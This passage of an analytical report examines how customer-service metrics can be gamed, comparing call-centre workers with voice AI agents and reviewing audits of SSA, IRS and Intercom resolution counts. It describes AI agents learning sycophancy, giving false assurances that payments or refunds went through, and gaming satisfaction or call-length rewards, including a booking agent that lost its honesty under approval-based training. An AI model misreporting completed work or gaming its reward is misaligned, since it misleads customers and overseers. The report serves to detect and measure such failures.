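The booking and shopping experiments therefore apply most directly to service calls, since both involve facts that the customer can't see. The GPT-4o episode adds evidence that approval from real users can help make a public product more sycophantic, but not that it makes agents lie about having completed work. Findings about agreement apply mainly when the caller has a mistaken belief or presses for a particular answer. A worried caller who asks "so it's definitely gone through, then?" about a payment that hasn't gone through invites both failures, because a "yes" agrees with the caller and misreports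 the payment.

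## What human call-centre workers did when judged by scores

Call-centre workers found ways to look productive at customers' expense long before voice agents existed. At an Israeli bank in 1999, some staff hung up on callers, which gave them extra rest and made their calls look quick. Satisfaction targets more closely resemble a reward for relieved-sounding callers, but there is less evidence about them, and most of it comes from trade sources. Research on how staff talk also finds that customers often respond better to signs of problem solving than to warmth.

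### Pressure on speed

The bank's call centre was small, with at most 13 regular staff on duty at once. From January to October, about 7% of the calls they answered lasted less than ten seconds. The manager found that staff had hung up on most of these callers. The bank acted against the practice in October, after many customers complained about being cut off, and the share fell to about 2% in November and December.

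Staff differed greatly in how many of their calls were very short. In July, 865 of one worker's 2,416 calls (36%) lasted less than ten seconds, compared with 9 of a colleague's 980. By November, the first worker had 4 such calls out of 1,793.

Researchers who analysed the bank's phone records noted that hang-ups often result from incentives that put too much weight on short calls or on the number of calls handled. At this bank the immediate motive was rest, so the case doesn't prove that a target caused the behaviour, but a target for average call length would have rewarded it. Calls averaged 185 seconds in the first ten months and 200 seconds in the last two. If each hang-up took about 5 seconds, hang-ups would explain about 10 seconds of that difference. A manager who saw only the average could have mistaken the hang-ups for efficiency.

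In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) studied chat support staff at a large US software company. The workers' bonuses usually depended on chats per hour and the share of chats resolved, and managers estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of take-home pay. Managers coached each worker weekly, but often just pointed out a weak number, such as a long handling time, without explaining how to diagnose problems better.

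A bonus for resolved chats can also tempt staff to close a case too early if they decide when it counts as resolved. The study was about an AI tool and wasn't designed to detect gaming, so it can't show whether anyone did this.

### Pressure on satisfaction

Many companies link each survey result to the worker who dealt with the customer, and some let it affect pay. ICMI's *Survey Results Should Not be an Agent Incentive*, an article from a trade publisher for contact centres, warns that workers may then ask customers directly for good feedback, or transfer upset customers to a colleague so that the survey counts against the colleague instead. Its only concrete example is from a Las Vegas hotel, where a display opposite the lifts nudged guests towards a 9 or 10 in their post-stay survey. The article can help managers spot these tactics, but it has no figures on how often call-centre workers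 use them.

Transfers can raise a score considerably. Suppose a worker takes 100 calls, 80 customers would give a good rating, and every customer who gets a survey answers it. If the worker transfers 10 of the 20 unhappy customers, the share of good ratings rises from 80% to

$$\frac{80}{100-10} \approx 89\%.$$

No customer is any happier, and ten of them have to explain their problem again.

Staff keeping unhappy callers from the survey may also partly explain why so many LATAM Airlines callers who never reached it called again.

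A voice agent could learn the same habit if its reward were an average over only the calls it finished itself, because transferring anyone who sounded annoyed would raise that average. A company could prevent this by tracking how transferred calls turn out, though it should not penalize the agent for sending a caller to someone better able to help.

Companies also teach staff to improve customers' reactions without changing the service. *Kick-Ass Customer Service* (Dixon, Ponomareff and colleagues, 2017), a *Harvard Business Review* article, recommends this as "experience engineering". Its example is a cable operator whose customers disliked waiting at home for up to eight hours for a next-day repair. Staff began to also offer a two-hour window three business days later, and most customers then gladly chose the eight-hour window.

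These customers got a true description and a real choice, so the tactic is far milder than a false assurance. But those who took the next-day repair received the same service as before and felt better about it. A satisfaction score would therefore show an improvement that a measure of repair speed would not.

ICMI recommends using surveys and sentiment analysis to find out why customers are unhappy, but advises companies not to base staff incentives on such measures.

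### Warmth and problem solving

Research on airline staff suggests that warmth may not be the best way to please someone with a problem. In *Frontline Problem-Solving Effectiveness*, Marinova, Singh and Singh (2018) analysed 102 encounters from *Airline*, a television series filmed with easyJet passengers in Britain and Southwest passengers in the United States. They divided each encounter into two to five segments and measured the employee's use of two kinds of words. "Solving" words, such as "investigate" and "transfer", suggested competence or action. "Relational" words, such as "sorry" and "appreciate", suggested sympathy or courtesy.

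Assistants then watched clips without sound and rated the customer's face, posture and gestures. The resulting measure, which Marinova and colleagues call customer satisfaction, shows how satisfied customers looked, not whether they got their bag or their flight. It is therefore closer to detected satisfaction than to a survey rating, except that people did the detecting instead of software.

Solving language went with more satisfied-looking customers, especially late in an encounter, but the link weakened when the employee also used a lot of relational language. With the employee's facial expressions and gestures at an average level, the study's estimates give

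$$\text{effect of solving language} \approx -0.03 + 0.13\,t - (0.01 + 0.09\,t)\,R,$$

where $t$ is the segment, from 1 to 5, and $R$ is the amount of relational language, in roughly standard deviations above or below average. In the fifth segment, the effect is about 0.62 at an average level of relational language and 1.54 when that level is two standard deviations lower. When it is two standard deviations higher, the effect is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Smiles and other positive expressions weakened the effect in the same way.

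The encounters took place face to face and in front of a camera crew, and the producers cut them to ten minutes or less. The same researchers avoided some of these difficulties in an experiment, in which they played recordings to 568 people who had flown in the previous two years. In each recording, automated voices acted out a conversation about a lost bag or a missed flight. The amount of solving language and relational language the employee used varied, but the customer always got the same outcome.

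| Change in the employee's language | Lost bag: effect on satisfaction | Missed flight: effect on satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| More solving, with little warmth | +0.78 | +0.94 |
| More solving, with much warmth | +0.21 (not significant) | +0.44 |
| More warmth, with little solving | +0.18 (not significant) | +0.07 (not significant) |
| More warmth, with much solving | −0.39 | −0.43 |

The researchers measured the effects on a score they derived from seven-point scales. Grants from the Marketing Science Institute and a university business school paid for the research.

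The outcome never changed in the experiment, so the employee pleased listeners simply by sounding more capable and active. A satisfaction reward could therefore favour a voice agent that learns to sound this way without getting any more done, as well as one that concentrates on the problem. The agent could also learn to give false assurances briskly, since a phrase like "That's all taken care of" doesn't need to sound especially warm.

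### "Controllers" and "Empathizers"

Dixon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from a study of 1,440 service staff in several industries, whom they sorted into seven personality types. "Empathizers", who listen sympathetically and enjoy solving other people's problems, made up 32% of the staff. "Controllers", who take charge and tell customers what to do, made up 15%. Of the managers surveyed, 42% preferred Empathizers and 2% preferred Controllers. But Controllers ranked first for performance, and Empathizers ranked fourth.

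The ranking is weak evidence about solved problems. It combined how easy staff made things for customers with other measures, including satisfaction and average handling time, so speed and customers' impressions could both have helped the Controllers. The article gives ranks without effect sizes, but Gartner's *7 Customer Service Personality Types*, a web page about the same study, puts the Controllers' advantage at 10%. Interviews showed that Controllers understood customers' frustrations too, so the two types are less opposed than their names suggest. All four authors worked for CEB, a firm that advised companies on customer service, and the article promotes an interview guide they created for hiring Controllers.

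According to the article, most staff end calls by asking, "Have I fully resolved your issue today?", while Controllers warn the customer about a related problem that often follows, to avoid a second call. The question invites a polite "yes", which is the acknowledgement scored under the contact-centre rubric. The warning may leave the customer less relieved, even if it prevents a second call.

Microsoft, which sells contact-centre software, now applies this research to AI agents. In its guide, it says Controllers have better first-contact resolution, although the original article reports no figures for that measure. In the guide's model reply to a customer with a duplicate charge, the Controller says, "I'm removing it now and crediting your account." This reply is excellent if the credit goes through, but if the payment system returns an error, it gives the customer the same false assurance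 as in the refund call.

### When an AI tool made staff more empathetic

The study of the software company's chat staff is the best evidence against the idea that pleasing customers gets in the way of solving their problems. The company gave staff an AI assistant that suggested replies and technical documents during chats. The assistant's developer had trained it on past conversations labelled with outcomes such as whether the problem was solved and how long the chat took, then trained it further to favour empathetic replies.

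Staff got access to the tool at different times, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, because training places were limited. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could therefore compare changes in each worker's results with changes among workers who didn't yet have it. Their data cover 5,172 workers and about 3 million chats.

| Measure | Starting level | Change with the AI assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Problems resolved per hour | 1.97 | +0.30 |
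| Chats handled per hour | 2.4 | +0.37 |
| Average length of a chat | 43 minutes | −3.7 minutes |
| Share of chats resolved | 82% | +1.3 percentage points (not significant) |
| Net promoter score, from a customer survey | 80 | −0.12 (no meaningful change) |
| Tone of customers' messages, from −1 to +1 | 0.14 (average for the whole study) | +0.18 |
| Customers asking for a manager | About 6% of chats | Down by almost 25% |

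Problems resolved per hour is the number of chats per hour multiplied by the share resolved. Faster work alone accounts for the gain:

$$(2.4 + 0.37) \times 0.82 \approx 2.27 = 1.97 + 0.30.$$

The tool made customers' messages more positive by about half a standard deviation, without reducing the average share of problems that staff resolved. A more empathetic style can therefore be compatible with good service.

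In the same results, customers' tone improved a lot, while the survey score stayed level and the resolution rate barely changed. A company that judged the assistant by tone would have concluded that quality had greatly improved, though staff were not solving a noticeably larger share of problems. Customers may have had good reason to be more pleasant, since their chats were shorter.

The most skilled workers' customers sounded more positive, though the improvement was smaller than for other staff, while these workers' resolution rates and survey scores fell by a small but statistically significant amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these workers or led them to accept adequate replies instead of writing better ones. A company that measured only customers' tone would have missed these declines.

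Staff in the experiment could ignore the AI's suggestions and followed only about 38% of them, so a person still decided what to tell the customer. Nobody was rewarded for customers' tone. The study therefore shows that an empathetic assistant can work well under human control, but it doesn't test an agent that speaks to callers directly and learns from their reactions.

### How far the comparison holds for a voice agent

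A voice agent doesn't need to hang up on customers to get a rest, but it might still learn to hang up if its reward favoured short calls or calls that end without a transfer to a human. Workers understand their targets and decide whether to cheat, but training can produce the same behaviour in an agent that has no information about how the company scores it.

Several of the bank's workers rarely hung up on anyone, although they had the same opportunity as the worst offender. Conscience, colleagues or fear of being caught may have restrained them. A language model's nearest equivalent to these restraints is the honesty it has before reward training. The booking agent soon lost that honesty when it was trained on simulated users' approval.

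Workers can also object to a bad measure. Dixon and colleagues describe a large bank that scored its staff against a strict checklist and received 20 to 30 appeals a month. After the bank switched to judging broader skills, appeals fell to fewer than five. A voice agent trained on the old checklist would have learned to satisfy it rather than object to it.

The biggest difference between call-centre workers and a voice agent is scale. Suppose 20 workers share the calls equally, and one of them gives a false assurance after half of the failed payments on their own calls, while the others never do. Callers then hear a false assurance after 2.5% of failed payments. If a single voice agent with that worker's habit takes all the calls, the figure is 50%.

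Such a widespread habit is also easier to catch. If a false assurance follows a share $p$ of failed payments, the chance of finding at least one in $n$ randomly chosen cases is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With 20 cases, the chance is about 40% for the human team and almost 100% for the voice agent. Retraining the agent could then correct the habit on every call at once, whereas a manager has to find and deal with each worker separately.

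This advantage depends on someone comparing the agent's words with the payment records. The bank's phone system had timed every call since January 1999, and hang-ups are easy to spot in a list of call lengths, but they continued until customers complained in large numbers. False assurances are harder to spot that way, because a call with one lasts about as long as a successful call and usually ends with the caller thanking the agent.

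## Checks of whether callers' problems were solved in services now running

A company can find false assurances only by comparing what its agent told callers with what happened afterwards. Several methods can do this, but large services that already use automated phone lines have published few such comparisons. The US Social Security Administration, for example, counts a call as served when its automated system handles it, and doesn't offer those callers the survey that asks whether their issue was resolved.

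### Five ways to check a call

Matching calls to account records is the most direct method. In the refund call, an auditor would note that the agent said "that's all taken care of" and look for a completed payment of the right amount. The auditor would find the failure even if the caller never noticed it. But auditors would miss any problem that isn't in the records, such as the bag missing from an order marked as delivered, and they couldn't use the records to tell whether advice was good.

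The records themselves may be wrong. In the audit *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS), found that some IRS reports showed one employee handling as many as 603 chats at once on a system that allowed three.

Counting repeat contacts takes little effort because software can search every customer's history. Accounting Today's *IRS tax-exempt unit faces its own backlogs* mentions 10,000 taxpayers who had to call three or more times about the same tax return. But this count can't distinguish callers who give up from those whose problems are solved. At LATAM Airlines, 60% of callers who said their issue was unsolved didn't call again within a day, so a one-day count would wrongly include them among the solved cases. The count also misses people who phone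 from another number or go to a branch instead.

A company can also ask customers a week or two later whether a promised refund has arrived. Many people won't answer, and some won't have checked.

Surveys at the end of a call also miss people whose calls were cut off. In *The IRS Does Not Accurately Measure the Quality of Telephone Service*, the Taxpayer Advocate Service, an independent office within the IRS, suggests inviting callers at the start of the call to take a survey and asking how to reach them afterwards, so that someone whose call drops could still respond.

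In a test call, an auditor poses as a customer with a problem whose correct solution is already known. The auditor can present the same problem every month and compare the results. But test calls cover only the situations the auditor thinks of, and the company must set up test accounts before the auditor can ask for a refund.

Test calls can also reveal long waits that are missing from a published average. Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025) describes calls to the Social Security Administration by a senator's staff, who waited an hour and 45 minutes on average. The agency's "average speed of answer" for June 2025 was 13.3 minutes, but that figure counts callers who accept the first offer of a callback as waiting zero minutes. The staff's calls measured only waiting. Test calls that check whether problems were solved would have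 to follow each request to its outcome.

The last method is expert review. For TIGTA's *Taxpayers Continue to Experience Customer Service Issues* (2026), auditors listened to 200 recorded calls to human staff at the IRS, and 52 of them (26%) fell short of the agency's standards. In 14 cases the caller got inaccurate information, and in nine the caller was told to expect a transfer but the call ended instead. Staff were courteous in more than 96% of all the calls, so a courtesy score would have missed most of these failures.

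Experts can recognize a wrong answer that the caller believes, but they still need the payment records to check a promised refund.

### How many calls to check

The *false-resolution rate* is the share of calls recorded as resolved in which the problem remains unsolved. To estimate it, a company can draw calls at random from those it recorded as resolved and check each one. If $p$ is the expected rate and $e$ is the margin of error, the number of calls needed for 95% confidence is about

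$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{e^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9}{0.02^2} \approx 864.$$

A company that expects a rate near 10% and wants to measure it to within 2 percentage points needs to check about 864 calls. This number is almost the same whether the company handles a hundred thousand calls a month or ten million.

Comparing two versions of an agent takes more checked calls than measuring one. With 864 checked calls for each version and rates near 10%, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.8 percentage points. Reducing it to 2 points takes about 1,730 checked calls per version.

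The formula assumes random choice, and a larger sample can't make up for its absence. Suppose the true rate is 10%, but the company checks only calls whose customers answer a follow-up message. If 40% of customers with solved problems answer and only 20% of the others do, the company will find a rate of

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.2}{0.1 \times 0.2 + 0.9 \times 0.4} \approx 5.3\%.$$

Collecting ten thousand answers would reduce the margin of error without correcting the figure. The company must choose calls at random and also find out what happened in nearly all of them. Account records help because they don't depend on the customer's willingness to reply.

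TIGTA planned its review of recorded calls for an error rate of 10% and a margin of 6 points, for which the formula gives 96 calls. The auditors drew 200 at random from two groups of phone lines and found that failures were more common than they had planned for. For the group that handles taxpayers' accounts, they estimated that 34% of callers got poor service, with a 95% interval from about 21% to 48%. That estimate is enough to establish a serious problem but too imprecise to detect a small improvement the following year.

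Rare failures need a sample of their own. If payments fail on 2% of calls, a random sample of 864 will include only about 17 failed payments. The company can draw a separate random sample from the calls with payment errors and then combine the two groups according to their share of all calls. Suppose it finds false assurances in half of the calls with errors and in 3% of the rest. The overall rate is

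$$0.02 \times 0.50 + 0.98 \times 0.03 \approx 3.9\%,$$

which looks tolerable until someone sees the 50%. A company that also uses checked calls in the agent's reward must prevent the agent from recognizing them.

### The Social Security phone line

The Social Security Administration, which pays US retirement and disability benefits, runs one of the largest phone services to have had an official audit. Its national number uses a conversational bot that answers 74 common questions. *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025), by the agency's inspector general, covers the year to September 2025, when the line received 93.5 million calls.

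| What happened to the call | Calls | Counted as served? |
|---|---|---|
| The automated system handled it | 35 million | Yes |
| An employee handled it | 33 million | Yes |
| The call was abandoned | 23 million | No |
| The caller got a busy message | 3 million | No |

The inspector general recalculated the agency's published figures and found them accurate. The audit also found that service had improved, with 65% more callers served than the year before. But a count of calls handled does not measure how many callers got what they needed.

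SSA counts a call as abandoned in the automated system if the caller hangs up without giving a response or completing a task. So a caller who answers one of the bot's questions, hears something irrelevant and hangs up seems to count as served. KFF Health News describes a call by John McGing, a former SSA employee trying to prevent overpayments to his son that the government might later reclaim. The bot kept giving stock answers to questions he hadn't asked. It eventually malfunctioned and passed him to a person, but a less persistent caller might have given up.

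SSA measures resolution by surveying callers after they speak with an employee, and 87% of those who answered said their issue was resolved on first contact. Callers who used only the automated system don't get that survey, so the figure leaves out about half of everyone served. SSA collects opinions on its automated services through its website, but it can't calculate a resolution rate for automated calls from a general feedback page.

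Even the growth in automated calls is hard to interpret, because the agency counted each answer from the automated system as a separate call until it corrected this in April 2025. The inspector general considers the figures accurate from May onwards. AARP, an organization for older Americans, reports that self-service handled 1.6 million of about 5.1 million calls in September 2025, well below its average for the year of almost 2.9 million a month. Double counting may explain part of the difference, but a new benefits law also brought unusually heavy demand early in the year. By June 2026, the automated system was handling nearly 40% of calls, according to SSA (2026).

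The agency now publicly describes calls as "resolved", where it used to say "served". In January, SSA (2026) said that 90% of calls were "resolved via self-service" or by another convenient route. In September 2025, the line served 5.1 million callers, and callers abandoned another 911,000 calls in the queue. Even if every served caller got the right answer, no more than 85% of these calls were resolved. The 90% figure must therefore cover a later period with better results or exclude people who never got through.

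### The tax agency's voice bots

The IRS introduced a voice bot for common questions in January 2022. That June it added one that verifies callers' identity and lets them set up payment plans or make payments. TIGTA's *Telephone Level of Service and Average Wait Times* (2025) says the agency added voice bots partly to reduce the number of people trying to reach staff.

For years, the main measure of the IRS's phone service was "level of service", which indicates how readily callers who want a person can reach one. The IRS reported 88% for the 2024 tax-filing season. In the same fiscal year, employees transferred about a third of calls to another employee without resolving them. Some of those transfers were necessary, for example to find an interpreter. At the time, the IRS was developing a measure of whether callers' problems were resolved on first contact, based on what other organizations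 use.

The IRS told the Taxpayer Advocate Service that by October 2026 it would introduce a "Customer Response Rate", which counts answered calls and chats together with closed paper cases. The agency describes the result as the percentage of taxpayer inquiries resolved, so an answered call would count as a resolved inquiry. The advocate replied that the measure had to show whether the taxpayer's issue was actually resolved.

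The advocate also asked for a measure of this kind for voice bots and chatbots. The IRS responded by pointing to its existing surveys, in which users report whether they were satisfied, whether the bot was easy to use and whether it helped with their issue. The last question concerns the outcome, at least as the user sees it just after the conversation. The advocate still considered the surveys insufficient because they don't show why a conversation failed.

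TIGTA's 2026 audit of chat tools covered the chatbot and human-staffed chats of the IRS unit that collects overdue taxes, and expressly left voice bots out of its tests. Its findings therefore show how the agency has measured a related service. Staff there closed each chat with a code, and the "resolved or deflected" category included both satisfied inquiries and referrals elsewhere in the agency. Even so, only 46% of recorded chats in 2023 and 2024 fell into this category. The true share is uncertain because the reports contained 22,628 more codes than chats.

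A referral is a weak sign that a problem was solved. Cohn (2026) reports in *IRS referrals get bogged down* that passing inquiries to other units can lead to delays and lost referrals. A chat could still be recorded as resolved even if the taxpayer's inquiry is lost this way.

The auditors also tested the chatbot themselves. For 44 of 53 search terms, it either didn't recognize the term or gave an insufficient response. The chatbot uses prepared answers rather than generative AI, so these failures don't indicate how a modern voice agent would perform.

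At the end of a session, the chatbot asked users two questions about whether its information was helpful and told them that their feedback would improve the service. IRS officials told TIGTA that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers. The agency assured the advocate, however, that it already collects survey data from its bots. The two statements may concern different surveys. The IRS agreed to all nine of the audit's recommendations, including one to set performance measures for its chat tools.

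### Disputed call volumes at Commonwealth Bank

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia told the Finance Sector Union that it would cut 90 jobs. It planned to replace 45 of them with a voice bot on its customer inquiry line, according to American Banker's *Australia's CBA halts AI-driven layoffs amid union pressure*. The bank said its AI had reduced the number of calls reaching staff, by about 2,000 a week according to People Matters' *Commonwealth Bank of Australia reverses plan to cut 45 customer service roles*.

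Workers gave a different account. In *WIN*, the Finance Sector Union says that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union says it took the matter to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal, because the bank refused to be open about the volumes. The bank then reversed the 45 job cuts and apologized to the workers. It confirmed to Information Age that it had been wrong to decide the jobs were no longer needed.

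The bank's admission was about staffing and doesn't settle whether the figure of 2,000 was true. Both sides could have been right about the calls. If total demand grew by 3,000 calls a week and the bot took 2,000, staff would still have had 1,000 more to answer.

Even an agreed figure would not show how many problems the bot solved, because callers who give up also reduce the number of calls reaching staff. If one of them phones again and insists on speaking to a person, total call volume rises. The bank would have needed to track individual customers to distinguish these cases from calls the bot handled well.

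### A field experiment at a telecommunications company

A natural field experiment at a large telecommunications company gives better evidence of how voice AI affects a phone service. The company replaced its traditional phone menu with a voice-based AI system. Early results showed longer calls but fewer complaints. A later analysis found that callers spent more time with the machine and demand for human staff rose, but both increases were temporary.

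The temporary rise suggests that a new system's results in its first weeks can be misleading. Callers may need time to learn how to talk to it, and the system may improve with use.

Fewer complaints are an encouraging sign that callers' problems are being solved, but counting complaints can't replace checking account records. A caller who believes a false assurance has no reason to complain until they discover that the problem remains.

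### When a customer's silence counts as a resolution

Companies that buy a service agent often rely on the seller's count of resolved conversations, and sometimes pay based on it. Intercom charges $0.99 for each resolution by its agent, Fin, over chat and email. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* sets out Intercom's rules.

| What the customer does after Fin's answer | Intercom's classification | Charge |
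|---|---|---|
| Replies with something like "Ok thanks" | Confirmed resolution | $0.99 |
| Leaves without asking for more help | Assumed resolution | $0.99 |
| Asks for a person | Escalation | Usually none |
| Returns later to the same conversation for more help | No longer a resolution | Removed |
| Ignores a clarifying question from Fin | Abandoned | None |

Silence after an answer therefore counts as success. Sher states that Intercom charges even when a customer is frustrated with the answer and leaves. Fin is meant to hand frustrated customers to a person at no charge, but it can do this only when it detects their frustration. Even when a customer asks for a person, the conversation can count as resolved if Fin has been set to collect more information first and the customer stops responding.

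The stricter category, confirmed resolutions, can also include unsolved problems, because a polite closing "thanks" can count as confirmation. In a chat version of the refund call, the customer would thank Fin for the false assurance, and Intercom would record a confirmed resolution and charge for it. Intercom would remove the charge only if the customer came back to the same conversation. If Fin instead detected the payment error as a failed procedure, it would escalate the case without charge.

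Stripe's *Intercom on the evolution of value-based pricing for AI agents like Fin* describes the pricing more favorably, saying Intercom charges only when a customer confirms that the answer resolved the issue. It doesn't mention counting a customer's silence as a resolution. In *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, a discussion on Intercom's customer forum, one user reported in January 2025 that close to 30% of conversations ended in confirmed resolutions and called "assumed resolution" a misnomer. The figure reflects one company's experience with an older version of the product.

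Charging per resolution gives the seller a reason to improve the agent, but also to define resolution broadly. Intercom also charges $0.99 when Fin hands a conversation to a person as part of a procedure the buyer has set up, which reduces the incentive to avoid handoffs. Like the IRS's "resolved or deflected", this counts some handoffs as successes, but Intercom gives them a separate name, so the buyer can tell them apart from resolutions.

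A buyer can check the count by comparing a random sample of billed resolutions with its own records. If 10% of 100,000 billed resolutions were false, the buyer would have paid $9,900 for unsolved problems, not counting the cost of the customers' later calls. Intercom prices its voice agent separately and does not publish the rate, so a buyer of the phone version should ask whether a hang-up counts as silence.

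### Telling callers that software is judging their emotions

Under Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act, an organization that uses an emotion recognition system must tell the people exposed to it that the system is operating, with a narrow exception for law enforcement. A company that analyses the tone of callers' voices in the EU to detect satisfaction therefore has to inform them. The Act's timetable set this duty to begin on 2 August 2026.

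The Act defines these systems as ones that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, which can include the sound of a voice. Software that scores only the words in a transcript probably falls outside the definition. If so, two companies could produce similar satisfaction scores, but only the one that analyzed sound would have to tell its callers.

Since February 2025, the Act has banned using such systems to infer emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. A company may therefore analyse a caller's voice for signs of relief if it tells the caller, but it generally may not do the same to the employee who answers.

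The disclosure duty doesn't require a company to show that its score reflects what callers feel, or that satisfied-sounding callers had their problems solved. Disclosure may also make callers' tone a less reliable guide to how the call went, because callers who know that software is measuring their frustration might exaggerate it to reach a person sooner.
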